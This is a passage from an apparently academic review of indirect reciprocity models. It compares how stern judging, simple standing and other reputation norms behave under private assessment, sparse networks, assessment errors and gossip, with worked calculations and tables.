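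At the lower boundary, the average person knows about √N others, which is 10 people in a population of 100, 100 in a population of 10,000 and 1,000 in a population of a million. At the upper boundary, the average person knows everybody except one, whatever the population size. The range in which opinions keep changing therefore widens as the population grows.

Oishi and colleagues expect the upper boundary to matter only for networks of moderate size, such as those linking a few hundred states or the members of a firm. They consider the lower boundary relevant to large online networks, where the number of contacts per person does not grow with the size of the network. In some models of social balance, opinions also stop settling as links are added, but among the models they compare, only stern judging leads to settled opinions again in very dense networks.

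### The neighbour who does not see the act

In the earlier example with one missing link, Dan was a non-observing neighbour. He had links to the donor, Cleo, and to an observer, Ada, but not to the recipient, Ben, so he still thought well of Cleo after Ada had turned against her.

In one sentence, Oishi and colleagues reverse this definition, so that the neighbour knows the recipient but not the donor. Their diagrams and derivations use the link to the donor, and only a person with that link has an opinion of the donor that can go out of date.

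The formula for stern judging shows how a non-observing neighbour affects a triangle. Let o be an observer and n another person who knows both o and the donor.

- If n sees the act, the new value of Φ(o,n,d) is the old value of Φ(o,n,r). The triangle with the donor takes over the state of the triangle with the recipient, so on average the share of balanced triangles does not change.
- If n does not see the act, the new value of Φ(o,n,d) is its old value times Φ(o,d,r). The result is balanced only if both old values were balanced or both were unbalanced.

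If 95 per cent of these products are +1 and they are independent, the share falls to 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5 per cent, after an act that n does not see.

Each act also repairs triangles. Two of the six products for the donor, the recipient and an observer always become +1. A third becomes +1 if the observer and the recipient hold the same opinion of each other. Whether opinions settle depends on whether these repairs outweigh the damage.

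Close to a stationary configuration, let b be the small amount by which the average product falls short of 1. Each observer then brings a gain of between 2b and 3b. Each non-observing neighbour of that observer brings a loss of about 3b, because the observer's new opinion of the donor enters three products in their triangle. If an observer has λ such neighbours on average, the gain exceeds the loss when λ is below a limit somewhere between 2/3 and 1. A person is a non-observing neighbour of a given observer if that person has links to the donor and the observer and none to the recipient, so

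λ = N · p² · (1 − p)

In a population of 100 with p = 0.5, about 25 people know the donor but not the recipient. Half of them also know a given observer, so λ is 12.5.

This count leaves out triangles made up of the donor and two observers, which are rare in sparse networks but dominate in dense ones. Oishi and colleagues include them in a mean-field calculation, which replaces every individual product with the population average. With T = N·p² for the average number of third-party observers, opinions settle if

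3 · [(3 + 2T)/(1 + T) − 3λ] + T · p · (1 − 2λ) > 0

The paper gives the fraction as (2 + T)/(1 + T), but its update rules lead to (3 + 2T)/(1 + T). The second fraction also produces the paper's stated range of 2/3 to 1 for the limit in sparse networks. In dense networks T is large, so the last term decides the sign and λ must be below 1/2. The table applies the condition to a population of 100, which has 4,950 possible links.

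| Link probability p | Missing links, on average | Third-party observers per act, T | Non-observing neighbours per observer, λ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4,900 | 0.01 | 0.01 | settles |
| 0.05 | 4,700 | 0.25 | 0.24 | settles |
| 0.5 | 2,475 | 25 | 12.5 | keeps changing |
| 0.99 | 50 | 98 | 0.98 | keeps changing |
| 0.999 | 5 | 99.8 | 0.10 | settles |

For N = 100, the condition gives boundaries at about p = 0.096 and p = 0.995. About 25 missing links out of 4,950 are therefore enough to keep opinions changing.

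For the same population size, Oishi and colleagues report that the imbalance in their simulations fell quickly to zero when p was below 0.01 or above 0.99. The upper threshold fits the scaling, since N·(1 − p) is 1 at p = 0.99, and it is not far from the mean-field value. The lower threshold does not fit, because N·p² is only 0.01 at p = 0.01 and reaches 1 at p = 0.1, ten times the reported value. At p = 0.01, a random network of 100 people has no triangles in about six cases out of seven, and its imbalance is then zero whatever people think of one another. A misprint for 0.1 would explain the discrepancy. Chance clusters of triangles might also keep opinions changing in some networks below 0.1.

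### Few links but many triangles

Random networks with few links have hardly any triangles. In real social networks, two people who share an acquaintance often know each other, so triangles are common even where links are few. Kuroda and colleagues tested stern judging on a network of 351,299 mobile-phone users, in which two people have a link if they have called each other. They looked for clusters of triangles joined by shared links and ran simulations on four of them, again without errors and starting from random opinions. For each cluster, the table compares two numbers of third-party observers, one assuming random links and one based on the cluster's actual triangles.

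| Cluster | People | Links | Observers per act if links were random, N·p² | Actual observers per act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,641 | 15,906 | 0.006 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 2,571 | 11,253 | 0.03 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 307 | 773 | 0.08 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 156 | 537 | 0.31 | 3.3 |

In all four clusters N·p² is well below 1, so opinions would settle in random networks with as many people and links. In 100 simulations of each cluster, opinions never settled. The number of triangles did not predict the level of imbalance exactly either. Kuroda and colleagues found that the clusters' imbalance lay between that of random networks with the same number of triangles and that of random networks with the same number of groups of four people who all know one another.

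Within a cluster, triangles with many others close by are the least stable. Kuroda and colleagues measured the distance between triangles in steps across shared links. The rank correlation between a triangle's closeness to the others and how often its opinions change ranged from 0.59 in the largest cluster to 0.93 in cluster 3. In the two largest clusters, closeness predicted instability better when they ignored triangles more than three or four steps away, which suggests that a triangle's instability depends mostly on its near neighbours.

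These results give less reason to expect opinions to settle in large online networks. But the four clusters contain only about 7 per cent of the phone network's links. A link that belongs to no triangle settles as soon as the two people have good opinions of themselves and one of them acts as donor towards the other. In a large sparse population, most opinions could therefore be fixed while some closely knit groups keep changing theirs.

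### Lattices and trees of triangles

Bae and colleagues considered two regular structures in their 2024 paper. In a triangular lattice, people stand at the corners of a grid of equilateral triangles and know their six nearest neighbours. In a tree of triangles, the triangles share links and branch outwards without closing into larger loops. Both structures have few links per person, but every linked pair has two common neighbours.

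Bae and colleagues used the energy model to approximate stern judging on these structures, rather than solving stern judging itself. The two models coincide if every pair has one common neighbour, or if every pair has two and ties between the neighbours' influences are broken at random. The approximation also treats all opinions as mutual, which is nearly true after a short time.

The approximation lets Bae and colleagues use exact solutions from physics. They replace every link with a point that is either good or bad, and let the three points of each triangle interact. This turns the lattice into a kagome lattice and the tree into a Husimi tree, both of which physicists have already solved. Both systems are disordered at every level of noise above zero. Bae and colleagues conclude that stern judging would also leave sparse structures of this kind disordered.

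This is weaker evidence than the simulations on random networks, because disorder in the energy model does not require opinions to keep changing. On the tree of triangles, each new triangle adds two new links, so it can be balanced or unbalanced whatever the state of the others. As the noise goes to zero, nearly every triangle becomes balanced, yet good and bad relations remain equally common. If all the triangles were balanced, stern judging without errors would not change any opinions.

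Counting non-observing neighbours gives more direct support. In both structures, an act has two third-party observers, who do not know each other. The donor and each observer share exactly one neighbour besides the recipient, and that neighbour does not know the recipient, so T = 2 and λ = 1. Because the observers do not know each other, only the first part of the mean-field condition applies. It requires λ to be below 7/9, so it fails, and opinions should keep changing. However, averages are a crude guide where people deal repeatedly with the same few neighbours.

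### Other norms, and errors

Opinions do settle under L4 on random networks. Kuroda and colleagues simulated the leading eight without errors on random networks of 50 people, with p between 0.1 and 1. At intermediate densities, opinions kept changing only under L2, L5 and stern judging (L6). They settled under the four norms that excuse a good donor for helping a bad recipient (L1, L3, L4 and L7). Judging (L8) does not excuse such a donor, but opinions still settled under it, probably because three mutual enemies can remain enemies and because a bad donor becomes good only by helping someone the observer considers good.

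Opinions can settle without reaching paradise. Suppose Ada and Ben know each other but have no common neighbour, and both think well of themselves. Under all of the leading eight, Ben judges Ada good if she helps him and bad if she refuses. The excuse for refusing to help a bad person never applies, because Ben does not consider himself bad. The first act between them fixes their relation, which is hostile about half the time if opinions start random. In a population of 100 with p = 0.05, about 78 per cent of linked pairs have no common neighbour, so around 39 per cent of all linked pairs end up enemies even under L4.

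Rare assessment errors do not remove this hostility. If Ben wrongly records Ada as bad after she has helped him, the outcome depends on who is the next donor. If it is Ada, she helps him and corrects the mistake. If it is Ben, he refuses her and they become enemies. An error between enemies likewise makes them friends with probability one half. In the long run, half of the pairs without common neighbours are therefore hostile under any of the eight norms. L4 favours paradise only when third parties see the act.

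Network structure can also confine cooperation to small communities. Santos, Santos and colleagues (2021), in *Social Network Interventions to Prevent Reciprocity-driven Polarization*, simulated 1,000 people in eight communities, with an average of six neighbours each and an error probability of 0.01. Under stern judging, people mostly cooperated with their neighbours, but few people elsewhere in the population would have helped them. Cooperation across the whole population recovered when enough links between communities replaced links within them. Under image scoring and simple standing, people cooperated less within communities, but population-wide cooperation recovered with fewer links between communities. Unlike in the random-network simulations, people copy successful neighbours' strategies, and one observer's verdict spreads to all of that observer's neighbours, so opinions are partly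 shared.

*Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025) points out that theorists of indirect reciprocity have usually worked with averages over a well-mixed population, in which anyone can meet anyone. Le and colleagues studied mixtures of L4 and stern judging on complete graphs. It is still an open question how L4 and the other norms respond to repeated assessment errors on networks with missing links, where some acts have many observers and others have none.

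## Frequent errors: how many people think well of each person

On a complete graph of 500 people with ε = 0.02, about ten people record the wrong verdict in each round, so opinions have no time to settle between errors. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022), in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, describe such a population by each person's goodness, the share of the population that regards that person as good. If 70 out of 100 people think well of Ben, his goodness is 0.7. This describes a population of 100 with 100 numbers instead of the 10,000 entries of its image matrix.

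### How an act changes the donor's goodness

Everyone in this model observes every act and judges it by the same rule, which is image scoring, simple standing, stern judging or shunning. Donors help the recipients they consider good. None of these rules depends on the donor's earlier reputation, so each act completely replaces the donor's previous goodness.

Suppose Ada helps Ben in a population of 100 that follows stern judging with ε = 0.02. The 70 people who think well of Ben should judge Ada good, and 98 per cent of them do, or 68.6 people on average. The 30 who think badly of him should judge her bad, but 2 per cent of them record "good" by mistake, which adds 0.6. Ada's new goodness is therefore about 0.69. If she had refused Ben, it would have been 0.7 · 0.02 + 0.3 · 0.98, or about 0.31.

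The same calculation works for any rule. If the recipient's goodness is p, a share p of observers apply the rule's verdict for a good recipient and the other 1 − p apply its verdict for a bad one. Observers form a good opinion of the donor with probability 1 − ε if their verdict is "good" and ε if it is "bad". Each rule therefore has a helping map and a refusing map, which are functions from the recipient's goodness to the donor's new goodness.

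| Rule | Donor's new goodness after helping | Donor's new goodness after refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 1 − ε | ε |
| Simple standing | 1 − ε | (1 − ε) − (1 − 2ε)p |
| Stern judging | ε + (1 − 2ε)p | (1 − ε) − (1 − 2ε)p |
| Shunning | ε + (1 − 2ε)p | ε |

If a map contains p, a disagreement about the recipient carries over to the donor. Otherwise, observers agree about the donor after the act unless new errors divide them. Stern judging is the only one of the four rules with p in both maps.

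The recipient's goodness, p, also determines how likely each map is to apply. A donor thinks well of the recipient with probability p, and so helps with probability p if there are no action errors. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki also allow action errors, in which donors do the opposite of what they intended with probability e, so the probability of help becomes p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. The distribution of goodness is at equilibrium when donors' acts reproduce the distribution from which they drew their recipients.

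### The equilibrium under each rule

The table gives the equilibrium for each rule and the average goodness that follows from it at two settings.

| Rule | Equilibrium | Average goodness, ε = 0.02, no action errors | Average goodness, both error rates 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | everyone near 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Image scoring | half at 1 − ε, half at ε | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Simple standing | most people high, a few very low | 0.96 | 0.77 |
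| Shunning | nearly everyone low | 0.02 | 0.12 |

Under stern judging with ε = 0.02, a donor who helps a recipient with goodness 0.7 ends up at 0.692, and one who refuses ends up at 0.308. Every act multiplies the distance from one half by 1 − 2ε, so at this error rate a chain of 17 acts halves the distance. A higher error rate moves goodness toward one half faster but doesn't change the end point. At ε = 0 the distance never shrinks, and a population that starts with a goodness of 0.7 for everyone keeps the values 0.7 and 0.3 forever. These values match the 70 to 30 division that Oishi and colleagues derived in 2012 for a population without errors.

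In a finite population of N people, goodness under stern judging varies around one half with a standard deviation of 1/(2√N), the same as for the share of heads in N fair coin tosses. For 500 people, this is about 0.02.

Image scoring also has an average goodness of one half, but nobody's own goodness is near that value. Donors who have just helped have a goodness of 1 − ε, and those who have just refused have a goodness of ε. If h is the average goodness, a share h of donors help, so the next average is h(1 − ε) + (1 − h)ε, which equals h only when h is one half. This result depends on action errors being equally likely in both directions. If donors sometimes fail to help but never help by mistake, the average is lower. With a failure rate of 0.05 and ε = 0.02, it is about 0.23.

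Under shunning, everyone who refuses to help has a goodness of ε, whoever the recipient was. Helping hardly improves a donor's reputation, because most observers think badly of the recipient and condemn the help. With ε = 0.02 and no action errors, about 98 per cent of people have a goodness of 0.02. Another 2 per cent have helped one of them and have a goodness of 0.04. More errors raise average goodness, because people gain good opinions mainly through errors.

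### Simple standing at ε = 0.02

Simple standing produces the most varied distribution. Anyone who helps moves to a goodness of 0.98, which Fujimoto and Ohtsuki call class 1. Anyone who refuses a person in class 1 moves to class 2, anyone who refuses a person in class 2 moves to class 3, and so on without end. The refusing map gives the goodness of each class from the one before:

- class 2: 0.98 − 0.96 · 0.98 = 0.039
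- class 3: 0.98 − 0.96 · 0.039 = 0.942
- class 4: 0.98 − 0.96 · 0.942 = 0.075

The size of each class also follows from the size of the one before. To enter class 2, a donor must draw a recipient in class 1 and think badly of that person, so class 2 is 1 − 0.98 = 0.02 times as large as class 1. Class 3 is 0.96 times as large as class 2, because nearly everyone refuses a recipient in class 2. The classes must add up to the whole population, which gives these shares.

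| Class | Most recent act as donor | Goodness | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | helped somebody | 0.98 | 96.0% |
| 2 | refused somebody in class 1 | 0.04 | 1.9% |
| 3 | refused somebody in class 2 | 0.94 | 1.8% |
| 4 | refused somebody in class 3 | 0.08 | 0.1% |
| 5 and above | refused somebody in class 4 or above | between 0.1 and 0.91 | 0.1% |

The average goodness and the share of people in class 1 are both 0.96, because donors help with a probability equal to the average goodness and everyone who helps enters class 1. For small ε, Murase and Hilbe give an approximation with only three classes, whose goodness values are 1 − ε, 2ε and 1 − 3ε and whose shares of the population are about 1 − 2ε, ε and ε, respectively. The average goodness is then about 1 − 2ε.

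#### Falling into the low class and getting out

Suppose Ben has just helped somebody. In a population of 100, about 98 people now think well of him, and the other two, including Ada, made an assessment error. When Ada is next the donor and Ben the recipient, she refuses to help him. Of the 98 people who think well of Ben, 96 condemn her for refusing a good person and two approve by mistake. Ada and the other person who misjudged Ben think the refusal was justified. Only about four people out of 100 now think well of Ada, although she followed the rule correctly.

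Her low reputation doesn't affect her opinions of others, so when she is next a donor, she still considers 96 per cent of possible recipients good and helps if she meets one of them. Everyone who sees this without error judges her good, and she returns to class 1. She can also recover by refusing somebody in class 2, which puts her in class 3. She stays in class 2 only if she again refuses a well-regarded person, which happens about 2 per cent of the time.

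Almost nobody would help her until her next turn as donor. She is a recipient once on average during that time, so she loses about one act of help because of the fall in her reputation.

Observers approve of donors in more situations under simple standing than under stern judging, yet a person in class 2 has much lower goodness than anyone under stern judging. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki explain that most people have an excellent reputation under simple standing, so nearly all observers condemn anyone who refuses to help one of these people. Under stern judging, half the observers think badly of any recipient, so half approve of any refusal.

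### The fit to simulation

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki tested these results by simulating 500 people with both error rates at 0.1. They ran each population for 100 turns per person, then recorded everyone's goodness 1,000 times, at intervals of one turn per person. At these error rates, simple standing should in theory have classes at goodness 0.90, 0.18 and 0.76, containing about 71, 13 and 10 per cent of the population.

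In a finite population each class becomes a narrow bell curve, because the number of observers who make an error varies from act to act. For class 1 under simple standing, the standard deviation is 0.013. The calculated curves fit the simulated distributions closely for all four rules. This test covers a fairly high error rate, at which opinions reach equilibrium quickly.

The method requires everyone to observe every act. If some people miss an act, they keep their old opinions of the donor, so the donor's new goodness also depends on the old one. Krellner and Han (2023), in *We both think you did wrong*, note this limit and propose an approximate model for populations in which only some people observe. Their model tracks average goodness and average agreement instead of the whole distribution.

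### An earlier proof of the one-half result

Uchida and Sasaki had already proved that average goodness under stern judging is one half. Their model has an infinite population in which a fraction q of people observe each act. Its two unknowns are the probability that a random person thinks well of another and the probability that two random people both think well of a third.

An equation for the second unknown would normally include the opinions of three judges, which would require another equation, and so on. Under stern judging the terms with three judges cancel, so two equations are enough. They reduce to a quadratic whose solutions are one half and a value greater than 1, which cannot be a probability.

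The argument is shorter if everyone observes. Let A be the probability that two people agree about a third. Under stern judging, an observer judges the donor good if the two agree about the recipient, apart from errors, so the average goodness h satisfies

h = ε + (1 − 2ε)A

Two observers agree about the donor if they agreed about the recipient and neither or both make an error, or if they disagreed and exactly one makes an error. In equilibrium this gives

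A − ½ = (1 − 2ε)² · (A − ½)

If ε is between 0 and ½, the only solution is A = ½, and the first equation then gives h = ½.

Uchida and Sasaki's result also covers populations without assessment errors, as long as some people miss each act. It excludes only populations in which everyone observes every act and nobody makes an assessment error.

*Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) extended the goodness calculation to all 16 rules that depend only on the act and the recipient's standing. It found that stern judging and three other rules give everyone a goodness of one half. Oishi and colleagues had found in 2012 that, under these same four rules, no act earns the same verdict from every observer.

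### Two camps or random disagreement

Uchida and Sasaki concluded that people under stern judging end up with random opinions of one another. Their simulation, which had an error probability of 0.01, supports this. A goodness of one half does not, because half the population also thinks well of each person when there are two hostile camps of equal size. In 2024, Bae and colleagues made the same point about the 2022 goodness calculation.

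The spread of goodness also does not show whether the population is divided. Under stern judging, reversing all of one person's relations with others leaves the long-run probabilities unchanged at any error rate. At a random moment in the long run, other people's opinions of Ben are therefore distributed like independent coin tosses, whether the population has two camps or no structure.

Another measure is how often two people agree about a third. Krellner and Han compare this rate with h² + (1 − h)², the rate expected if opinions were independent. The comparison reveals structure under other rules. Under image scoring with ε = 0.02, for example, two people agree 96 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for independent opinions, because nearly everyone approves of a helper and condemns a refuser. In simulations of 100 people who all observed every act, Krellner and Han found agreement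 at least 5 percentage points above the independent rate in about a quarter of cases where donors helped only people they liked.

Under stern judging, however, two people agree half the time whether opinions are random or the population is divided into two equal camps, since two people are as likely to be in the same equal-sized camp as in different ones. Unequal camps would be distinguishable from random opinions. With a division of 70 to 30, two people agree 58 per cent of the time, and goodness is 0.7 in the larger camp and 0.3 in the smaller.

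#### Measuring the difference with triangles

Goodness and agreement both concern opinions about one person at a time. Detecting camps requires a measure that combines opinions about different people. One such measure is the imbalance that Oishi and colleagues used for networks with missing links, which is 1 minus the average product of the three opinions in a triangle.

The imbalance is 0 with two camps and about 1 with random opinions. Applying the test to an image matrix only requires drawing many groups of three people and averaging the groups' products.

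For stern judging on a complete graph, the average product follows nearly the same equation as the earlier measure of whether two observers who agree about one person also agree about another. When ε is small, this gives

imbalance ≈ 4Nε / (1 + 4Nε)

For a population of 100, the three measures compare as follows.

| Error probability ε | Average goodness | Chance that two people agree about a third | Imbalance |
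|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.98 |

Goodness and agreement are the same in every row, but the imbalance rises as opinions go from forming nearly perfect camps to being nearly random. With 500 people and ε = 0.1, as in Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's simulation, the imbalance is above 0.99.

Isagozawa and colleagues use a closely related index to study groups under stern judging. It averages the same kind of product over triangles that all include the same person. It is 1 for two exclusive groups and about 0 when the groups have dissolved. In their simulations, everyone observed every act and assessed it without error, but donors sometimes failed to give the help they intended. The index fell in proportion to the rate of these failures, regardless of population size.

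Action errors do less damage than assessment errors because everyone sees the same act, whereas an assessment error creates a disagreement that later acts can spread. Suppose Ada means to help her friend Ben but fails. Her own group condemns her and the other group approves, but members of each group still agree with one another about her. Her next successful act as donor restores her usual reputation in both groups. At any moment, the only people with the wrong reputation are those whose most recent act failed, so the index falls in proportion to the failure rate.

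Missing information alone can also leave groups visible. Isagozawa and colleagues simulated 100 people without errors, where each initial opinion was good with probability 0.8 and 99 per cent of the population saw each act. Two imperfect groups remained after 20,000 rounds. In larger populations, a smaller share of missing observers was enough to disturb group formation.

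## From private to public assessment: how far opinions must agree

Under public assessment, simple standing and stern judging both keep nearly everyone in good standing. When people judge separately, simple standing still keeps nearly everyone in good standing, but under stern judging each person has the approval of only about half the population. In their 2024 framework, Murase and Hilbe attribute the difference to how often people agree about the same person. They place private and public assessment on one scale and calculate how much agreement a rule needs before cooperation can last.

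### Two probabilities

Let the average goodness h be the probability that a random person, Cleo, thinks well of another, Ben. Let h_G be the probability that a third person, Ada, thinks well of Ben, given that Cleo does. Then h_G equals h if Ada's opinion is independent of Cleo's, and 1 if everyone always agrees.

The probability that Ada thinks well of Ben when Cleo thinks badly of him, h_B, follows from h and h_G. Cleo is as likely to approve of Ben while Ada disapproves as Ada is to approve while Cleo disapproves, so h(1 − h_G) = (1 − h)h_B.

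The average goodness h does not determine h_G. For example, under image scoring with ε = 0.02 and everybody watching, h is only 0.5 but h_G is 0.96.

For a given norm, however, each value of h_G allows only one value of h. Let R(x, y) be the probability that an observer judges a donor good if the donor's opinion of the recipient is x and the observer's is y. In the long run,

h = h·h_G · R(good, good) + h(1 − h_G) · [R(good, bad) + R(bad, good)] + (1 − 2h + h·h_G) · R(bad, bad)

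The three terms cover the cases where donor and observer both think well of the recipient, disagree, or both think badly of the recipient. The equation becomes simpler for a particular rule. Under simple standing, an observer condemns a donor only for refusing somebody the observer considers good, so the donor must think badly of the recipient and the observer well. That happens with probability h(1 − h_G), which gives

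h = (1 − ε) − (1 − 2ε) · h(1 − h_G)

Under stern judging, the observer condemns the donor whenever the two disagree, which is twice as likely:

h = (1 − ε) − (1 − 2ε) · 2h(1 − h_G)

The value of h_G depends on who judges each act and whether people talk to one another. The table compares three arrangements at ε = 0.02.

| Who judges an act | Simple standing, h | Simple standing, h_G | Stern judging, h | Stern judging, h_G |
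|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random observer, for themselves only | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Everyone, separately | 0.96 | 0.978 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One observer, on everyone's behalf | 0.98 | 1 | 0.98 | 1 |

When each act has only one observer, Ada and Cleo have usually judged Ben on different acts, so their opinions are independent. When everyone observes each act, agreement rises under simple standing but not under stern judging, where observers who disagree about the recipient always disagree about the donor too.

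Under simple standing, h approaches 1 as errors become rare even when opinions are independent, though slowly. At ε = 0.0001, about 1 per cent of opinions are still bad, a hundred times the error rate. But a high average reputation does not guarantee that people have reason to keep following the rule.

### What a donor gains by helping

Suppose everyone helps those they consider good and refuses the rest. Ada judges others by the same assessment rule as everyone else but can choose a different action rule. Helping lowers her payoff by c and may change what others think of her.

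People help Ada if they think well of her, and on average she is a recipient once for every time she is a donor. Raising the share of people who think well of her by one percentage point is therefore worth b/100. This value does not depend on the number of observers. In a population of 100, an act seen by a single observer changes one opinion instead of about 100, but that opinion lasts about 100 times as long because the same person rarely sees Ada act again.

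Let Δ_G be how much more likely an observer who thinks well of the recipient is to judge a donor good after help than after a refusal. Let Δ_B be the same difference for an observer who thinks badly of the recipient. Simple standing and stern judging both have Δ_G = 1 − 2ε. Simple standing has Δ_B = 0, since observers who think badly of the recipient approve of either act. Stern judging has Δ_B = −(1 − 2ε), since those observers condemn help.

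If Ada thinks well of the recipient, a random observer agrees with her with probability h_G. Her gain from helping rather than refusing is then

V_G = b · [h_G · Δ_G + (1 − h_G) · Δ_B] − c

If she thinks badly of the recipient, the observer thinks well of that person with probability h_B, and her gain is

V_B = b · [h_B · Δ_G + (1 − h_B) · Δ_B] − c

Suppose Ada helps a fraction x of the people she considers good and a fraction y of those she considers bad. Her average payoff is

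payoff = h · x · V_G + (1 − h) · y · V_B + constant

where the constant is the help she would receive if she always refused. The payoff is a straight-line function of x and of y, so unless a gain is exactly zero, the best choice for each is 0 or 1. Helping only the good is the best reply if V_G is positive and V_B is negative. If both are positive, Ada does best by always helping, and if both are negative, by always refusing.

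### Why independent opinions undermine cooperation

If opinions are independent, h_G and h_B both equal h, so V_G and V_B are equal. Ada should therefore treat everyone alike, and helping only the good is never the single best reply.

Under simple standing, with one observer per act and ε = 0.02, a donor gains 0.84b − c from each act of help. If b = 5 and c = 1, Ada gains 3.2 by helping, whatever she thinks of the recipient.

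| Ada's action rule, simple standing, one observer per act | Share who think well of her | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always help | 0.98 | 3.9 |
| Help only those she considers good | 0.875 | 3.5 |
| Always refuse | 0.14 | 0.7 |

If b/c is below about 1.19, always refusing is best instead. Under stern judging, h is one half, so the approval Ada gains from some observers by helping cancels the disapproval of others. Each act of help therefore lowers her payoff by c, and she should always refuse.

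Ada cannot use her opinion of Ben to predict what the next observer thinks of him, so to observers, a donor who helps only people she considers good looks the same as one who helps at random equally often. Murase and Hilbe confirmed this by simulating the simple standing rule in a population of 100. With one observer per act, people who helped at random 87.5 per cent of the time earned the same as those who followed the rule, however many random helpers there were. When everyone observed each act, random helpers who helped 96 per cent of the time earned less than rule-followers because they sometimes refused people whom nearly everybody considered good.

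Under a norm called generous scoring, observers approve of every donor who helps and forgive a refusal with a fixed probability, chosen so that the reputation gained by helping is worth exactly the cost of helping. At b/c = 5 and ε = 0.02, they would forgive about 79 per cent of refusals. Every action rule then earns the same payoff, so other action rules can spread by chance.

Murase and Hilbe extend the argument to norms with more than two grades of reputation and to more complex assessment rules. The argument applies to populations with one prevailing norm and one kind of newcomer, and does not rule out stable mixtures of several strategies.

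### When everyone watches

When everyone sees each act, Ada can infer something about others' opinions from her own. Under simple standing at ε = 0.02, when she thinks well of a recipient, 98 per cent of observers agree. When she thinks badly of a recipient, about 52 per cent of observers think well of that person. This is because about half of her bad opinions are her own errors about people whom everyone else likes, while the other half are about people who recently refused somebody popular and whom nearly everybody dislikes.

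A player gains by helping somebody she considers good if b/c is above 1/(0.96 · 0.978), or about 1.06, and by helping somebody she considers bad if b/c is above 1/(0.96 · 0.52), or about 2.0. Simple standing is therefore stable against other action rules only if b/c is between about 1.06 and 2.0. At b/c = 5, somebody who always helps earns 3.90, compared with 3.84 for somebody who follows the rule. The advantage is small because people rarely meet anyone they consider bad.

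Stern judging is not stable at any benefit in this model, because h_G is one half and V_G is therefore always −c. With b = 5 and c = 1, each person in a population of stern judges earns 2, while someone who always refuses to help earns 2.5, because half the population still thinks well of them.

In 2023, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki were the first to show analytically that cooperation can be evolutionarily stable under private assessment. They studied the 16 rules that depend only on the act and the recipient's standing, and tested each rule against every other by calculating separately how residents and newcomers regard each person. Three rules can be stable: simple standing, shunning, and a rule that condemns everybody. Of these, only simple standing produces high cooperation. Stern judging is unstable at any error probability above zero.

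Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found simple standing stable over a wider range of b/c than one to two. At ε = 0.1 and b/c = 3, no other rule could invade it, although by the calculation above people who always help should invade once b/c exceeds about 2.2. The results differ because the most generous newcomers in the 2023 paper approve of everyone but still make assessment errors, so they mistakenly refuse one recipient in ten. Most of these refusals hurt people whom others like, and the resulting loss of reputation outweighs the gain from helping unpopular people. The payoff formula gives an upper limit on b/c of about 4.4 for these newcomers, and about 14 at ε = 0.02. The upper limit therefore depends more on how generous a newcomer can be without making mistakes than on the rule itself.

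A rule between simple standing and stern judging does better than either. Murase and Hilbe simulated observers who approve of helping a bad recipient with a fixed probability, which is 1 under simple standing and 0 under stern judging. At a probability of one half, about 90 per cent of opinions were good, and conditional help was stable over a wide range of b/c. Under this rule, helping an unpopular person does some damage to a donor's reputation, which deters people from always helping, but observers still forgive enough to keep most reputations good. The stable range narrowed when fewer people saw each act and disappeared as the number of observers approached one.

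### How much gossip is enough

People can also come to agree by talking. In the gossip model described earlier, from *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2023), people alternate between judging donors privately and exchanging opinions until reputations settle. People who always help, always refuse or help only those they consider good then compare payoffs, and successful strategies spread.

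In one version of the model, people consult random peers. In each round of gossip, everybody adopts a randomly chosen person's opinion of, say, Ben. Two people who happen to consult the same person, which has probability 1/N, now agree. Otherwise they are as likely to disagree as before. Each round therefore multiplies the probability of disagreement by 1 − 1/N, and T rounds multiply it by about exp(−τ), where τ = T/N. Copying does not favour good or bad opinions, so gossip on its own leaves the average h unchanged. The probability of disagreement starts at 2h(1 − h) and ends at 2h(1 − h_G), so

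1 − h_G = (1 − h) · exp(−τ)

In the other version, each person consults the same source with probability Q. Two people who both consult it are certain to agree, so the probability of disagreement is multiplied by 1 − Q². The two versions are equivalent if exp(−τ) = 1 − Q².

#### Stern judging with a benefit of five times the cost

Under stern judging, V_G is positive if

b/c > 1 / [(2h_G − 1)(1 − 2ε)]

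Ada never gains by helping somebody she considers bad, because at least half of the observers also consider that person bad. So this is the only condition. At b/c = 5 and ε = 0.02, the condition requires 2h_G − 1 to exceed 1/4.8, so h_G must be above about 0.60. At that threshold, the equation for stern judging gives h = 0.557. The gossip relation then gives exp(−τ) = 0.396/0.443, so τ is about 0.11.

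Both strategies earn the same payoff here, which confirms that this is the turning point. Someone who helps only the good earns 4 · 0.557 = 2.23. Someone who always refuses has a good reputation with 44.5 per cent of the population and earns 5 · 0.445 = 2.23.

If everyone consults a peer about each person in every round of gossip, τ = 0.11 means about 11 rounds between one private judgment and the next in a population of 100, and about 113 rounds in a population of 1,000. If people consult a single source instead, about a third of them must do so, whatever the size of the population. Reaching agreement through peers therefore becomes much harder as the group grows. Murase and Hilbe suggest that the difficulty of aligning opinions limits the size of groups in which indirect reciprocity can sustain cooperation.

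The table shows what different amounts of peer gossip do for stern judging at ε = 0.02.

| Gossip τ | Rounds of gossip with 100 people | h | h_G | Lowest b/c at which helping only the good is stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | never stable |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 5.6 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 300 | 0.98 | 0.999 | 1.04 |

Cooperation can be stable even when people often refuse to help. Just above the threshold at b/c = 5, donors still refuse 44 per cent of recipients. Frequent cooperation under stern judging takes about ten times as much gossip.

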